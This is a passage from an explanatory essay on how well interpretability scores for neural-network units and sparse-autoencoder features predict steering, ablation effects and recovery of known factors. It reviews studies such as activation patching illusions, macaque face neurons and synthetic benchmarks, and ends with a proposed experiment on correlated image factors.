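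A neuron's activation does carry some information about its role. When Huang and colleagues chose neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept, swapping them had a much larger effect. Much of the failure therefore came from poor descriptions, which had received their high scores on only ten pieces of text per neuron, five of them chosen for very strong activation. But even these neurons worked only in large groups, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as expected.

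### Interpretability and steering

More recently, researchers have compared interpretability scores with steering, which means raising a feature's activation to change the output. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues did this in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) for all 65,536 directions of an autoencoder trained on CLIP's image encoder. They first matched each direction to a word, such as "bread", by comparing the direction's activations on many images with CLIP's scores for how well the word fitted those images. The interpretability score measured how close the match was.

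To measure steering, they gave LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, a plain white image. They set one direction to a high value and asked for a one-word description of the image. The direction scored well if the answer was close in meaning to its word. The researchers then divided the directions at the average of each score:

| | Steers better than average | Steers worse than average |
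|---|---|---|
| More interpretable than average | 12,348 | 13,022 |
| Less interpretable than average | 16,403 | 23,763 |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that only 18.8% of the directions are above average on both interpretability and steering. That figure is not very informative by itself, because it would be 17.0% if the two scores were unrelated. The interpretability score was a very weak guide to steering, since 48.7% of the more interpretable directions steered better than average, compared with 40.8% of the less interpretable ones.

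Even this may be too generous, because both scores depend on the same word. A direction matched to the wrong word would probably do badly on both. The researchers also steered UnCLIP, a model that generates images, and compared its pictures with the photographs that most activated each direction, so the word did not affect the steering score. In this test the order was reversed, and 45.0% of the more interpretable directions steered better than average, compared with 58.1% of the less interpretable ones. UnCLIP also differs from LLaVA in other ways, so the shared word may not fully explain the reversal.

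Results from language models are similar. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 autoencoders and finds a rank correlation of about 0.30 between interpretability and usefulness for steering. In roughly 65% of pairs, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering. Once the researchers selected the features that steered best, the correlation fell to about zero, and for the very best it could be negative.

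By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports on features that became more active when researchers edited a traffic light from green to red, or added a stop sign or a pedestrian. Directly increasing the activity of those features also tended to make the driving model brake. The comparison included only the features that responded most to each edit. Still, the results suggest that a feature's responses to controlled edits may be a better guide to its role than a score based on the images that activate it most.

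None of these studies used people's image-choice scores, so they can't show exactly how well those scores would predict the effects of steering or ablation. But they give little reason to expect a strong relationship.

### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can also mislead. Removing a unit may have little visible effect if other units are redundant with it, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this could help explain the conflicting results on selective units. A drop in performance is hard to interpret too. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), removing five attention heads, which move information between words in a language model, reduced performance more than removing matched controls. But there was only weak evidence that those heads mattered especially for the task under study.

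Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a less obvious problem. They studied activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another input. Researchers can also replace only the part that lies along a chosen direction *v*. If *a* and *b* are the activations for the two inputs, and *v* has length 1, the patched activation is

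*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*)*v*

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for images with stripes and −1 for images without them, but no later part of the network uses it. The second could make the network answer "zebra", but it is 0 for every image. A striped image therefore gives *a* = (1, 0), and an unstriped one gives *b* = (−1, 0).

Now take *v* = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between the two units. The formula gives

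(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second unit has gone from 0 to 1, and the network outputs "zebra". No image would have activated that unit, so the researcher has not found the direction that the network uses to detect stripes, although the result makes it look that way. One way to detect the problem is to replace the whole activation with (1, 0), which would have had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a language model that had to choose the right name from two. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching the misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

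Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the definition includes some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching, however, and on the same task they found another direction that further experiments confirmed.

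The example is a reason for caution about steering in vision too. Kulkarni and colleagues set directions to a high value while LLaVA was processing a white image, and ordinary photographs may never produce that state. If LLaVA then answers "bread", the direction can produce that answer, but this doesn't show that LLaVA relies on the direction when given a photograph of bread. Researchers could test that by switching the direction off on such photographs.

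### Detecting something and acting on it

A defender of the image-choice test could say that ablation and steering are irrelevant, because the test was only meant to show what a unit detects. Similarly, a person can know that a smoke alarm detects smoke without knowing whether it also turns on a sprinkler.

This is a fair answer to the evidence about what units do. A unit may still detect feathers even if removing it changes nothing, and people who recognise what it responds to have learned something true.

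But the answer doesn't apply to the occlusion study, which was about what activates a unit. People who had studied the images that activated a unit most strongly were only slightly better at predicting which part of a photograph affected the unit's activation than people who had seen none of those images.

It also doesn't help researchers who present the score as a measure of *mechanistic* interpretability, as the title of the 2023 study of nine networks does. Makelov and colleagues describe that field as the search for a rigorous understanding of the mechanisms and algorithms inside a model. To claim that kind of understanding of a unit, researchers need evidence of what happens when someone changes the unit, and a comparison, such as the same change to a randomly chosen unit.

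## Whether high scores go with recovery of known factors

Researchers need units whose correct interpretation they already know to measure how often people pass the image-choice test with the wrong idea of a feature. They rarely have such units, so *From superposition to sparse codes* proposes interpretability scores as a substitute for checking against the true factors. But researchers can't tell how good a substitute the scores are without comparing the two in at least a few cases.

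Researchers can create cases where the factors are known. A program that generates images can record every factor in each one. Researchers can also build activations from directions they choose, then check whether an autoencoder finds those directions. Even an ordinary network has some units whose intended function is known, such as the final-layer unit that should respond to goldfish. The human image-choice experiments instead tested units from hidden layers, and nobody knows what those represent.

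### Face neurons in a macaque

The closest evidence in vision comes from a macaque's brain. Klindt and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' recordings of how 159 neurons in a face area responded to 2,100 greyscale pictures of human and monkey faces. They ranked the faces by each neuron's response and ran the same simulated image-choice test they had used on artificial networks. They did the same for directions based on clusters of similar activity.

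For the factors, they used a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. Training pushes the numbers to vary independently. On faces, one number might track age and another the width of the smile. The researchers who made the recordings had trained 400 of these networks with different settings and starting points.

For every neuron and cluster, Klindt and colleagues found the β-VAE unit whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. Closer matches were strongly associated with higher simulated image-choice scores. This association was not guaranteed because, as they point out, recovering factors is a mathematical matter, while interpretability depends on what people find meaningful.

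They also compared neurons with clusters on two standard measures of factor recovery, and the clusters tended to do better on both. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each unit with a different factor, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation, and then averages over the pairs. The sign of a correlation doesn't matter. Suppose two units have these correlations with two factors:

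| | Age | Smile |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both units correlate mainly with age, but only one can be paired with it. The best pairing matches unit 1 with age and unit 2 with the smile, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and the comparison used the disentanglement part. A program learns to predict the factors from the units and records how much it relies on each unit for each factor. If a share *p*ⱼ of a unit's importance goes to factor *j*, and there are *K* factors, the unit's score is

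1 + Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log_K *p*ⱼ

A unit that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. With four factors, a unit that helps equally with two of them scores 0.5. The overall score is the average across units, weighted by their importance. Two units that both follow only age can each score 1 here, although the duplication would lower the MCC.

The macaque result is limited because nobody knows whether the β-VAE found the true factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone cannot settle this. Klindt and colleagues used whichever of the 400 models did best on a measure that doesn't require knowing the factors, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the model found them. The image-choice scores also came from the similarity model LPIPS, not from people.

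The two methods could agree because both depend on how faces look. A β-VAE learns by reconstructing images, so the faces that most activate one of its units probably look alike. A neuron that tracks this unit will then have similar-looking exemplars and score well on a test based on visual similarity, whether or not the unit is a true factor.

A neuron that responds to a mixture of factors can also seem to match one of them fairly well. If it responds equally to two independent factors, its correlation with each can be about 0.71. Klindt and colleagues also do not count the neurons with a high score and a poor match, although these exceptions to the trend matter most.

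### Units with a known job

Final-layer units avoid the problem of presumed factors, because each one is trained to match a known label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses these units to check a method for scoring written descriptions of units. The method generates pictures from a description and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of its scores is the probability that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does.

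The test covered 50 final-layer units in each of four networks. The correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and randomly chosen labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The method clearly distinguishes correct labels from random ones, but this is an easy distinction to make.

It should also beat some wrong descriptions that are harder to rule out. If someone described a stripes unit as a grass detector, the generator would probably draw empty meadows, and the unit would barely respond. But "zebra" would score almost perfectly for the same unit, because every generated zebra would have stripes. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise scores based on generated images in general for favouring descriptions that are too narrow.

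Kopf and colleagues then scored descriptions of hidden units, which have no known correct description to check against. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the descriptions from three methods averaged 0.44, 0.95 and 0.96. The method with the highest average chooses its descriptions by maximising much the same score.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the scores using units with known concepts, including final-layer units. They paired each unit with its correct description and with incorrect ones, then checked whether each score ranked the correct pairs above the rest. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives about 0.

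| Score | How well it ranked correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 0.81 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation, with half the sample from the strongest inputs | 0.66 |

AUC, the score they consider closest to the image-choice test, did far better than chance but clearly worse than correlation. Correlation lost more than 0.2 when half of the inputs came from the top of the range. However, this experiment scored descriptions against labels and didn't require anyone to work out a feature from pictures.

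The next step is to give people the ordinary image-choice test on final-layer units, where the Machine Interpretability Score was consistently low. If people also did badly, the test would be failing on the units researchers understand best.

### Functions and features made to order

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote more than 2,000 small functions and asked language models to work out what each one did. The functions handle numbers and text, not images, but some behave much like units. One takes a word and returns a number near 1 if the word relates to road transport. Others imitate polysemantic units by responding to either of two unrelated concepts. Another group looks up facts, such as a country's capital, sometimes with a built-in exception like returning "undefined" for South America.

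To score a description, a second language model reads it and picks which of three examples fits, so guessing would be right one third of the time. For a function that responds to Greek mythology, the options might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU".

GPT-4 wrote descriptions under three conditions. It saw a fixed set of examples, or chose its own inputs and observed the results, or did both:

| What GPT-4 could use | Concepts | Facts |
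|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Examples helped a great deal with concepts, because the models tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", from which they could learn nothing about a function that responds only to spiders. For facts, combining examples with experiments worked much better than using either alone. This supports using examples to find roughly where to look and experiments to check the details.

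Imperfect descriptions could also earn credit on the choice test. On functions that edit text, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, but the code it wrote for the same functions scored only 0.23 when the output had to be exactly right. For GPT-3.5, the scores were 0.66 and 0.13. Some of the gap must be because writing correct code is harder than describing a rule, but Schwettmann and colleagues also say that the choice test penalizes vague or slightly wrong descriptions less.

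The format may not be the problem. Schwettmann and colleagues found that having to choose between examples could separate "transportation" from "road transportation" better than asking a language model to grade the descriptions directly, because the experimenter can pick examples that bring out the difference. But the number of such examples matters. For facts with an exception, two of the ten questions came from the exception, so a description that missed it could still get the other eight right.

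Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a similar test for sparse autoencoders, *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activations generated from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained autoencoders with 4,096 directions and checked how well each learned direction detected the feature it matched best. The best type of autoencoder reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97.

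When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more strongly correlated, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately but detected individual features slightly less well. Their explanation is that an autoencoder can use one direction for several features that usually occur together. This is the stripes-and-grass problem inside the autoencoder, and it gets worse even as reconstruction accuracy, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality, improves.

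Korznikov and colleagues found an even larger gap with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder all accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a measure closer to an interpretability score than rebuilding accuracy is. In sparse probing, a simple classifier has to detect a feature using only a few of an autoencoder's directions, and its accuracy is the score. Chanin compared this score with the MCC for 35 autoencoders, this time matching directions by their angle to the true ones instead of by their activations. Higher scores tended to go with better recovery. For single features that the autoencoders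 could be expected to learn, the rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many directions the classifier could use.

But the score was uninformative near the top. With 16 directions allowed, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common score, which measures whether removing certain directions corrects a biased classifier, did worse. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, and it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this score.

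Chanin could not test scores based on written descriptions, because the artificial features have no meaning to describe. They don't correspond to pictures either, so nobody could run the image-choice test on them.

### A proposed experiment with correlated factors

An experiment with generated images could test the matter directly. What follows is a proposal, not an account of work that anyone has done.

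A program would draw simple scenes of an object that may have stripes and may stand on grass. Each factor would appear in half of the images. The researchers would set the correlation ρ between the two factors, so that both are present or both are absent in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the images. They would train several networks at each value of ρ to report both factors. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) is a precedent with language models. It compares low and high correlations between known concepts in the data used to train autoencoders. Steering one concept affected the others similarly in both cases.

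Next, the researchers would measure how much each factor changes each unit's activation. To do this, they can have the program redraw a scene without one factor, such as the stripes, and leave everything else the same. They would keep the units that depend almost entirely on one factor and separately analyse the units that respond to several factors.

People would then take the ordinary test, with images from the correlated collection. Afterwards they would see separating trials, in which one image shows stripes without grass and the other shows grass without stripes. They should get no feedback on the separating trials, because it would teach them the factor.

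Suppose a unit responds only to stripes, and the strong query is a random striped image and the weak query a random unstriped one. A participant who believes in grass has an expected ordinary score of exactly (1 + ρ)/2:

| Correlation between the factors | Ordinary trials, wrong factor | Separating trials, wrong factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0% |

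Someone who had found the stripes would score 100% on both kinds of trial. At a correlation of 0.9, about 40% of random sets of nine strong and nine weak references would contain no image that distinguishes the two factors. For those sets, people's choices on trials that separate the factors would depend on which factor they noticed.

Among units with an ordinary score of at least 90%, the main result would be the share for which people mostly chose the wrong factor in the separating trials. If this happened for 20 of 100 such units, the estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Each person should see several separating trials for the same unit, because an average of 50% could mean that everyone was guessing or that half were confidently wrong.

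Before paying participants, the researchers could run the Machine Interpretability Score's program on the same trials. Grass fills much of the picture, so a program that compares overall appearance might choose the grass even for a unit that responds to stripes. If people chose the stripes, they would be judging the images differently from the program.

If people rarely chose the wrong factor even at a correlation of 0.9, a high ordinary score would be good evidence that they had found the right one, at least in simple scenes. If they often chose the wrong one, the results would show at what correlation a high score stops being reliable. Photographs contain many more factors than these drawings, and some have no obvious name, so a good result would still need a second study in which an image editor adds or removes one factor at a time from real photographs.
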